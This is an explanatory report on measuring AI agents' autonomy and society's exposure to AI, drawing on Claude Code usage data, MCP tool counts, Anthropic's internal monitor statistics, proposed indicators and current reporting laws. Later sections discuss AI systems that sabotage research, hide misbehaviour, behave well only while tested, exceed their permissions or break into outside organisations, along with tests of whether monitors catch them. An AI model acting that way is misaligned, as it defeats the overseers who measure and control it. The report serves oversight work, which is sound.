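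### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

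Suppose the 100 longest of 10,000 turns average 10 minutes, and all 100 double in length. The median doesn't change, and the average rises by only six seconds. Anyone watching only those two figures would conclude that people were using the agent as before. But a 45-minute turn is 60 times as long as the median turn, and gives an agent much more opportunity to do damage before anyone looks.

Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. If a faster model does a 40-minute job in 20 minutes, the turn is half as long, even though the user has delegated the same work. Splitting the work among several agents working in parallel also shortens turns.

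From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the newcomers changed the mix of turns. Suppose experienced users let one turn in 500 run longer than 45 minutes, and new users never do. If each group accounts for half of all turns, one turn in 1,000 exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If more new users then double the total number of turns, only one in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes. The percentile falls, although experienced users behave as before and the number of long turns is the same. Publishing that number beside the percentile would reveal this.

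Anthropic suggested a second cause, that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. It thought the earlier rise reflected more than better models, because the line climbed smoothly instead of jumping at each new release. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, instead saw a rebound at the end of the same chart, coinciding with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The rebound was too recent for the chart to show whether it would last.

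### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code required the user's approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users caught the mistakes that mattered. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

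The difference between the groups also does not prove that individuals grow more trusting. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would help settle this.

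According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Claude Code's default was due to change on 14 August 2026 to "auto mode" for most kinds of subscriber, with an automated check approving most actions. If automatic approval rose after that date, part of the increase would reflect Anthropic's decision and not its users' trust. A graph that joined the periods before and after the change would have the same fault as a graph of antibiotic resistance that ignores a change in breakpoints.

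Approval rates also miss much of what people do to supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the results. A developer who approves everything automatically may still be doing all four. However, some treated passing a test as a guarantee that the code was correct, so a developer who reports reviewing the results may not have checked them thoroughly.

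Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these judgements from the text around each call, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls with human involvement are probably lower. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. A coding agent that makes 200 calls counts 100 times as much as an agent that issues a refund in two calls.

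A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted the actions that followed each prompt, a measure that doesn't depend on a model's speed. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, a prompt led to around ten actions. The average was about five when the user seemed new to the subject and 12 when the user seemed expert. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study left out non-interactive use, in which nobody prompts the agent as it works. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes much of the most autonomous use.

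### Capability and the autonomy people grant

A model may be capable of more autonomy than people grant it. METR, a nonprofit, measures capability by giving models tasks and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by a skilled person's working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

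These figures don't mean that users allow only a seventh of the autonomy the model could handle. Five hours is how long a person would need for the task, and a model might finish it in half an hour. METR's tests also involve no interruptions or real consequences. In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask questions, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

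Anthropic nevertheless sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites records of its own staff using Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic's employees know the tool unusually well, and programmers can test code before they use it. A 50% success rate may be good enough for drafting code, but it is too low for an agent that makes payments.

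If the overhang exists, autonomy can grow without a new model, and a regulator who followed only capability tests would not see the change. Users only have to change a setting, or the developer can change the default for them, as Anthropic reportedly did in August.

### Classifying public agent tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied agents from outside by counting the tools available to them. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. A small program called an MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, and many programmers publish their servers on the code-sharing site GitHub or in online registries. Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

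| Type of tool | What it does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds and reads data | Search for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

An AI model sorted the tools, and 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of them. They agreed with the model 81% of the time.

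Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because people adopted tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A count of published tools would have put the share much lower, since most of them still only read or analyse data.

"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could find for 3,854 of the servers. Each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a server has two tools that read email and eight that send or delete it, a thousand downloads would count as 2,000 uses of perception tools and 8,000 of action tools, even if every agent only read messages. Downloads also depend on how people install software. A company that sets up a fresh virtual computer for each job may download the same server hundreds of times, while one that keeps its own copy downloads it once. Stein therefore relies more on changes in the shares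 than on the totals, and warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

The study recorded each server's tools only once, so the rise must come from people downloading different servers, not from old servers adding new tools. If some early servers gained action tools before Stein recorded them, the figure for 2024 is too high and the real rise was larger.

The action share will become less useful as it approaches 100%. It also puts editing a text file in the same category as transferring money, and Stein suggests that future versions distinguish actions by how reversible or consequential they are. That would be hard for general-purpose tools, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or empty a bank account.

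### Payment tools and the trial with financial authorities

Stein's monitor is part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, it tracked tools that let agents make payments. The number of public servers with such tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. The number of payment tools seems to have grown roughly in line with the total, so there is little sign that agents were moving into finance especially fast. The figures also don't measure how much money agents moved.

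The monitor is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. Stein suggests that regulators use it to choose whom to interview and what usage data to request. Public tools can be an early sign of wider use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added one to its own chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

Private tools are the largest gap. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system has good reason to write its own tool and keep it off GitHub, so some of the highest-stakes uses are probably missing. AI already helps to create many public tools, and the share of new servers with signs of such help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Agents may also come to write their own tools as they need them, and Stein accepts that the method will stop working if they do.

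### Traces of other developers' agents

Outsiders have other ways to compare agents from several developers. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, in which tool use reached about 15% of the text processed by late 2025. Amplifying (2026) counts the marks that coding agents leave on public GitHub projects, which depend on whether an agent labels its work. The coding tool Cursor labelled almost nothing before February 2026, then roughly a million saved changes a month that spring. A graph of labelled work would therefore show a sudden boom, although Cursor had already been producing unlabelled code. Public projects also reveal little about GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft sells largely to companies that keep their code private.

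Customers can collect usage data themselves. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turn length from Claude Code's activity records, combined with data from GitHub. A regulator could in principle ask large firms for the same records without going through Anthropic.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One figure, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

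Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic based the index on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. For example, a new rating model might apply a looser standard for what counts as "most of a task", and the index would jump. Anthropic could check for this by having the old and new models rate the same records.

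The result would also depend on how such an index weights tasks. Suppose people lead 90 tasks and Claude leads 10. If Claude agents then take on 30 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, and every task counts equally, Claude's share rises from 10% to 31%, even though people haven't handed over any of their work.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people reviewed around 50 of them. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of the bad actions. Anthropic could find out which by planting actions that the monitor ought to block and publishing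 the share it caught. EARS-Net's organisers check laboratories in a similar way.

### Outside checks on a developer's figures

Most evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer chooses which measures to publish and when to stop, and its interests can bias the figures in different directions. A high automation figure can make its product more attractive to customers and investors, while evidence of poor oversight could bring regulation. Anthropic's autonomy study, for instance, advised governments against requiring a person to approve every action. The data support its point that experienced users supervise differently, but they don't show whether those users prevent more harm.

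Anthropic has let some outsiders study its data. An article on the brokerage site Webull describes researchers from Stanford and METR using an Anthropic platform designed to protect users' privacy. Outsiders can use such a platform to study their own questions, but they depend on the records Anthropic keeps. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'.

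METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than the usage studies, with access to Anthropic's staff for interviews and to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

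In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research much faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with an earlier period in which AI was already helping.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI development too. That is a reasonable argument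 for withholding the details from competitors, but a weaker one for withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy. The Federal Reserve, for example, already holds confidential loan records from competing banks. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

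## What an aggregate indicator of AI exposure and autonomy would need to measure

Developers' usage records, tool registries and regulators' surveys each cover part of AI use, but nobody can add them up because they are in different units, such as minutes of work, downloads and firms. An aggregate indicator would have to measure both how autonomously AI operates and how far important functions depend on it (exposure).

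Several published proposals contain pieces of such a measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI development. The Financial Stability Board has listed indicators for finance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways to detect a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. The seven quantities below draw on all three.

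| Quantity | Definition | Unit | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Important functions that would fall below an acceptable standard if AI stopped | % of functions on a fixed list | Firms' maps of what their critical operations rely on |
| Unapproved action | Consequential actions that AI takes before any person approves them | % of all consequential actions, by people or AI | Logs of payments and other decisions |
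| Human review | Reviewers' working time divided by the actions they must review | Seconds per action | Staff rotas, time-tracking software |
| Permissions | What agents may do without approval, and whether anyone can undo it | Largest possible loss before a person steps in | Access settings and spending limits |
| Concentration | How far AI-dependent functions rely on the same few models | Herfindahl index, up to 10,000 | Registers of critical suppliers |
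| Fallback time | Time needed to restore a function without AI | Hours or days | Withdrawal tests, real outages |
| Incidents | Harm or near misses involving AI | Number by severity, and per million actions | Incident reports |

### Functions that depend on AI

An organization can use AI without depending on it. A bank could immediately stop using a chatbot to polish staff emails, but it could not immediately stop using an AI model that is its only fraud filter.

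Someone other than the firms should draw up the list of important functions, which might include settling card payments, admitting emergency patients and deciding benefit claims. Otherwise, a bank that lists ten functions, four of which depend on AI, could cut its measured dependence from 40% to 20% by splitting one of the other six into 11 parts, which would bring the total to 20.

Banks already have some of the necessary records. International principles call for them to map the internal and external connections that their critical operations depend on, and the Financial Stability Board suggests looking for AI services on those maps. The Board considers a service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations.

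AI inside purchased software is easy to miss, so the board also proposes asking what share of a firm's outside applications rely on AI. Firms also classify the AI they know about in different ways. If two banks adapt the same outside model, one may report it as a supplier's model and the other as its own.

### Actions without prior approval

A company can hand over much more authority to AI without using it for many more decisions. In this example, it makes 10,000 consequential decisions a year:

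| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that involve AI | 60% | 62% |
| Share of those that no person approved first | 5% | 25% |
| Unapproved AI decisions, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 15.5% |
| Number of unapproved AI decisions | 300 | 1,550 |

Unapproved decisions have increased fivefold, although adoption looks flat. If the unapproved share of AI decisions had stayed at 5%, the extra adoption would have raised unapproved decisions only from 3% to 3.1% of all decisions. Almost all of the increase came from people no longer approving work that AI was already doing. A survey that measures only whether firms use AI would miss this change.

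Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for whole economies, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

These figures depend on which actions count as consequential. Stein used an American occupational database that rates the impact of decisions in each job from 0 to 100, and matched each agent tool to the jobs it supports. This method could give a tool for booking a surgeon's meetings the same rating as one for planning her operations. Anthropic instead had its model Claude score individual actions from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic considers these scores useful for comparing actions, but not precise.

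A fixed monetary threshold is simpler, but it can be gamed. If only payments above £1,000 count, an agent that sends ten payments of £900 adds nothing to the total.

### Review and influence

Measuring review time per action would reveal when people, like the bank clerk with 2,000 payments a day, approve actions without reading them. Two people who each spend six hours a day on reviews can give each action a minute if agents submit 720 a day, but only three seconds if agents submit 14,400.

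Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how long AI researchers spend on each activity, including reviewing AI output. But time is a poor measure of attention, and a reviewer with good tools may need only a few seconds. They therefore also propose taking random samples of AI-generated work and recording what review each item received, what defects it contained and when someone found them. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the work needs more oversight than it is getting.

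AI can also have a lot of influence without taking any action. If managers adopt every recommendation an AI system makes, the unapproved share is zero. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff after each major decision whether they adopted AI recommendations without significant changes. If staff do so 99% of the time, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Planting some bad recommendations and seeing whether staff reject them would help distinguish the two.

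*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for such influence in a large sample of real conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involve people's values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, but the study could not establish why.

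*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal definition:

disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the AI

Both terms use the person's original goals. If someone could achieve 50 alone and can expect 45 with the AI, disempowerment is 5. If they can expect 60, it is −10, so the AI has helped. Disempowerment is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a daily user would have managed alone. The definition also doesn't cover AI that changes what a person wants, which the paper leaves for future work.

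Kulveit and colleagues suggest three society-wide measures: AI's share of economic output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital; the proportion of popular content created by AI; and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. These are rough proxies, since laws, for example, were becoming more complicated long before AI. The paper leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Until someone can do that, these figures are better suited to research than to triggering regulatory requirements.

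### Permissions and the largest possible loss

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep a list of what their systems may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs. A bank or a hospital could keep the same kind of list, and firms that use agents have to set these permissions anyway.

Simply counting the permissions would say little, because "may refund up to £20" and "may use the company's bank account" would each count as one. Estimating the largest possible loss is more useful:

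largest loss = limit per action × actions per hour × hours until someone notices × share that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent can make 200 payments an hour, each of up to £500, without approval. If it works for eight hours before anyone checks, it can send out £800,000. If the bank could recover three-quarters of that, the largest loss would be £200,000, far more than the £500 limit suggests. Checking every hour would reduce the largest loss to £25,000 without changing the agent's permissions.

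Some harm, such as a leak of patients' records, has no price, so an indicator would need a separate count of permissions that could allow it. Written permissions may also differ from practice if managers readily grant exceptions. A regulator could check by comparing the written permissions with logs of what the AI agents did.

### Concentration on a few models

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers, adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four suppliers with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A single supplier gives 10,000.

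Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For an index of 5,200, that number is 1.9, so a market with four very unequal suppliers is about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers.

The concentration index should use each underlying model's share of AI-dependent functions. If four vendors each supply a quarter of the functions, but three of them rent the same model, the index is 2,500 by vendor and 75² + 25² = 6,250 by model.

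Analysts would need separate figures for outages and shared flaws. A bank that runs its own copy of a freely available model can carry on when the developer's servers fail, but its copy still has any flaws in the original. Stein points out that if a widely used model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, the fault spreads to every agent built on it.

The index can also fall while the danger grows, because it ignores how much depends on AI in the first place:

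| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that depend on AI | 10% | 60% |
| Shares of the four models | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |
| Herfindahl index | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| Functions affected if the largest model fails | 7% | 24% |

How much that failure matters depends on how quickly firms can switch to another model. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were studying this in depth.

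### Testing what happens without AI

A firm can report its estimated fallback time in a quarterly return, but it won't know whether the estimate is right until it has to work without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without large language models, and noticed how dependent they had become. One called themselves "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another said they would not have taken part if they'd had a coding assignment at the time, so voluntary tests probably miss some of the most dependent people.

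Firms would likewise prefer to hold a test on a quiet day, when it reveals least. Suppose a team of ten handles 1,000 insurance claims a day with AI and 200 without it. They might get through a one-day test by postponing less urgent work, but a five-day outage would leave 4,000 claims waiting. If the team could handle 1,100 a day once the AI was back, it would need 40 days to clear the backlog.

Unplanned outages provide some evidence of reliance on AI. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders were apparently relying on ChatGPT, although no regulator had a record of how many.

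A firm's own test also can't show what would happen if a shared model failed for every firm at once. Suppose ten insurers plan to switch to the same backup supplier, which has room for three of them. Each insurer would pass if tested alone, but in a real failure at least seven would have no backup. A regulator could discover this only by testing the insurers together or at least comparing their plans.

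Withdrawing AI from live services can do harm. A bank that switches off its fraud filter for a day will let some fraud through. It could instead give staff a random 5% of cases to handle by hand, or run the test on old transactions. Tests are still expensive, so a sensible system would collect frequent returns from every firm and occasionally test a few firms to see how far to trust the estimates in the returns.

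### Why incident counts come late

Incidents are the lagging measure in this set, and serious failures may be rare enough that a dangerous system goes years without one. If a company's agents take a million actions a year and make a disastrous error on average once in every 10 million, the company has about a 90% chance of a year without such an error.

As with antibiotic resistance, changes in detection can distort the trend. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year, and firms notice and report 20 of them. The next year only 80 happen, but better monitoring catches half, so reports double to 40. Planted failures would help estimate the share of incidents that firms detect.

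A regulator needs both the number of incidents and the rate per action. If incidents rise from 40 to 60 while actions rise from one million to three million, the rate halves, from 40 to 20 per million. The systems have become safer per action even though people are suffering more incidents.

Chan and colleagues would also record attempts by AI systems to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. Each report would include how the company detected the attempt, how serious it was and whether it looked deliberate or more like a misunderstood instruction. These counts are especially unreliable when a system tries to evade detection, so a low number is weak evidence of safety.

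### A single index or a set of indicators

A single index would be easier to publicise and follow. The Keeling curve is one line, and it would have had less influence as a table of seven measures. But the curve tracks one physical quantity, while an AI index would have to combine measures in different units, such as a percentage of functions and a number of hours. There is no natural way to add these, so someone would have to convert each one to a score and choose the weights.

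Averaging scores can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose an index averages three scores out of 100:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 40 | 40 |
| Unapproved action | 10 | 45 |
| Concentration | 70 | 35 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

The index has not changed, although unapproved action has more than quadrupled. Different weights would make it rise or fall, so firms and governments would have reason to argue about the weights instead of the risk.

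Subtracting safeguards from dangers creates a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as what AI systems can do minus society's capacity to control them. The paper accepts that neither has an agreed measure, so the gap is only a way of organising questions.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses separate indicators for how a company that supplies AI agents makes society more vulnerable, helps it cope with a failure and helps it adapt over time. For example, wide use of a product in critical infrastructure increases vulnerability, while tools that let customers spot a failing agent help them cope. The paper tries the method on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show what a company offers, but not whether its customers use it.

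Chan and colleagues recommend reading metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone. The Financial Stability Board likewise warns against relying on any single measure, at least for public data such as patents and job advertisements.

A small set of indicators, each with its own unit, therefore seems better than a composite index. Two would make good headline figures because they are easy to understand: the share of consequential decisions that AI makes without approval, and the share of important functions that would stop if the most widely used model failed. A regulator could set a threshold for each in advance, which nobody had done for the credit-to-GDP gap before 2008.

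Keeping the set small is also practical. In the board's survey of financial authorities, fewer than half collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. One authority got a very high response to a voluntary survey and credited its simple questions.

### Whether dependence on AI can be reversed

One objection is that AI exposure is easier to reverse than a rise in carbon dioxide. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions in a minute, whereas the gas stays in the air for a very long time. If governments can undo dependence once it becomes dangerous, they have less need to watch it build up.

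This argument is good for permissions but weaker for skills. Suppose 100 clerks can process claims by hand, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only the AI-assisted method. After five years, 44 clerks can still process claims by hand, and after ten years, 20 can. The company may also have scrapped the old software by then. It could still withdraw the agent's permissions in a minute, but claims would then go unprocessed.

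*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skills collapse once AI passes a certain level of capability, and do not recover in the same way when AI is removed. With AI capability set at 0.9 in the model, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than the baseline. That relative gain is large, but if the baseline were only 10% of the original skill, people would keep about 19%. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

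Incentives can also make dependence on AI hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more valuable, any limit on it means giving up more, which strengthens the temptation to get around the limit. A country that cut back alone could also fall behind those that did not.

Dependence on AI need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to change the arrangement. A regulator can test whether they have kept these by tracking fallback time. If firms recover quickly in every test, their objection is largely right and dependence needs less attention. Recovery times that lengthen each year would mean that AI exposure is becoming harder to reverse, like the buildup of carbon dioxide.

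### Sudden jumps in capability

A slow-moving indicator may also be poorly suited to a technology that can change suddenly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, so there may be little time left to act once one looks alarming. They also describe how the index could barely register a big change. If AI has automated almost all of a research process but one human task holds up the rest, automating that task could greatly speed up the research yet hardly move the index.

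Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work in one day. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 11 days. If AI then does the remaining work at the same speed, the project takes just over one day. Raising the automated share from 90% to 100% therefore makes the project about ten times faster.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that human control over military systems may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It suggests that time-series forecasts, or studies that follow the same systems over time, might detect this decline. These methods suit a gradual loss of control but would not predict a sudden one.

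A regulator would need capability tests as well as exposure data. The tests give earlier warning, but they can become too easy to measure further progress. By early 2026, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

Exposure data would help limit the damage from a sudden change even if nobody predicted it. If a supplier replaces its model overnight, the new model inherits the permissions of every agent built on the old one. A regulator with an up-to-date list would know that morning which payment systems and hospitals had received it. Firms could also report immediately when they change an important model or remove an approval step, instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

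### Systems that behave well while watched

The hardest objection to answer is that a misaligned system might behave well while people are measuring it. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A company could then give a dangerous system more authority because of years of clean incident reports and successful reviews.

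Exposure data can't show whether that is happening. Their advantage is that most of them don't depend on how the system behaves. An agent's spending limit is the same whether the agent is reliable or deceptive, and so is the number of hospitals that use its model. Such figures put a bound on the possible damage but don't measure how likely it is.

How much could be lost at once depends heavily on how many agents run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each have an agent that could lose £200,000. If the agents run on unrelated models, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, about ten will fail and the firms will lose about £2 million. If they all run on one model with a 1% chance of being misaligned, the expected loss is still £2 million, but there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing £200 million at once. Until that happens, the firms sharing a model would probably record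 fewer incidents than firms using unrelated models.

The bound also assumes that agents cannot exceed their permissions. An agent that finds a security flaw may reach accounts it was never meant to use, and the loss could then be much larger than the list suggests. Chan and colleagues propose testing this by instructing AI systems to subvert a company's controls in a closed environment and measuring how often its monitors catch them. A low catch rate would be a reason to distrust the bound, but a high rate would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a system following instructions in a test may not try what it would try on its own.

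## Who can be required to supply AI usage data

Only the companies that build, host or use AI systems know most of the quantities in the previous section, and many have reasons to keep them private. Governments have begun to require information from AI developers, mostly through safety documents that describe how a company assesses and limits dangers, incident reports on particular failures, and audits of whether the company has followed the rules. To detect a slow build-up, a regulator also needs regular statistics on the same quantities, defined the same way each time, like those in a bank's call reports.

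### What current rules obtain

| Rules | Safety documents | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026) | Technical documents and answers, on request | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published safety framework, confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Within 15 days | None required |
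| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | Much the same as California | Within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | None specific to AI | Major incidents, extending to significant AI failures and near misses | None specific to AI |

None of these rules requires regular statistics on how much people use AI or how autonomously it acts.

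The European Commission has the broadest powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first information requests within weeks of gaining these powers. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

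According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and how they monitor their models after release. A developer could answer the monitoring question by describing its monitoring system, without giving any figures from it.

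The Commission could ask for figures too, but each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the information must bear on whether the developer is complying with the Act, so this power suits an investigation better than a quarterly questionnaire. The Act does treat the number of users as relevant to risk. When the Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can presume that the model has a large impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Commission needs only one count to check this threshold, not regular reports.

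The three American state laws put most of their duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws can also cover developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models. Congress could override the state laws, and California's expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

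These laws come closest to requiring a periodic return for AI that developers use themselves. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Under New York's version, the developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. Neither law specifies what figures a summary should contain. One developer could report how many agents it runs and how often people intervene, while another writes only that it considers the risk low, and both might comply.

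Legislators made these summaries confidential and removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A US bank can be fined $1 million for each day it leaves a knowingly false report uncorrected.

### Incident reports and audits

The American laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

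In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so these incidents would probably have counted only if the models had also deceived their developers in the way the laws describe. California must publish its first yearly summary of incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The number of incidents in these summaries could stay close to zero for years while companies hand more and more work to AI.

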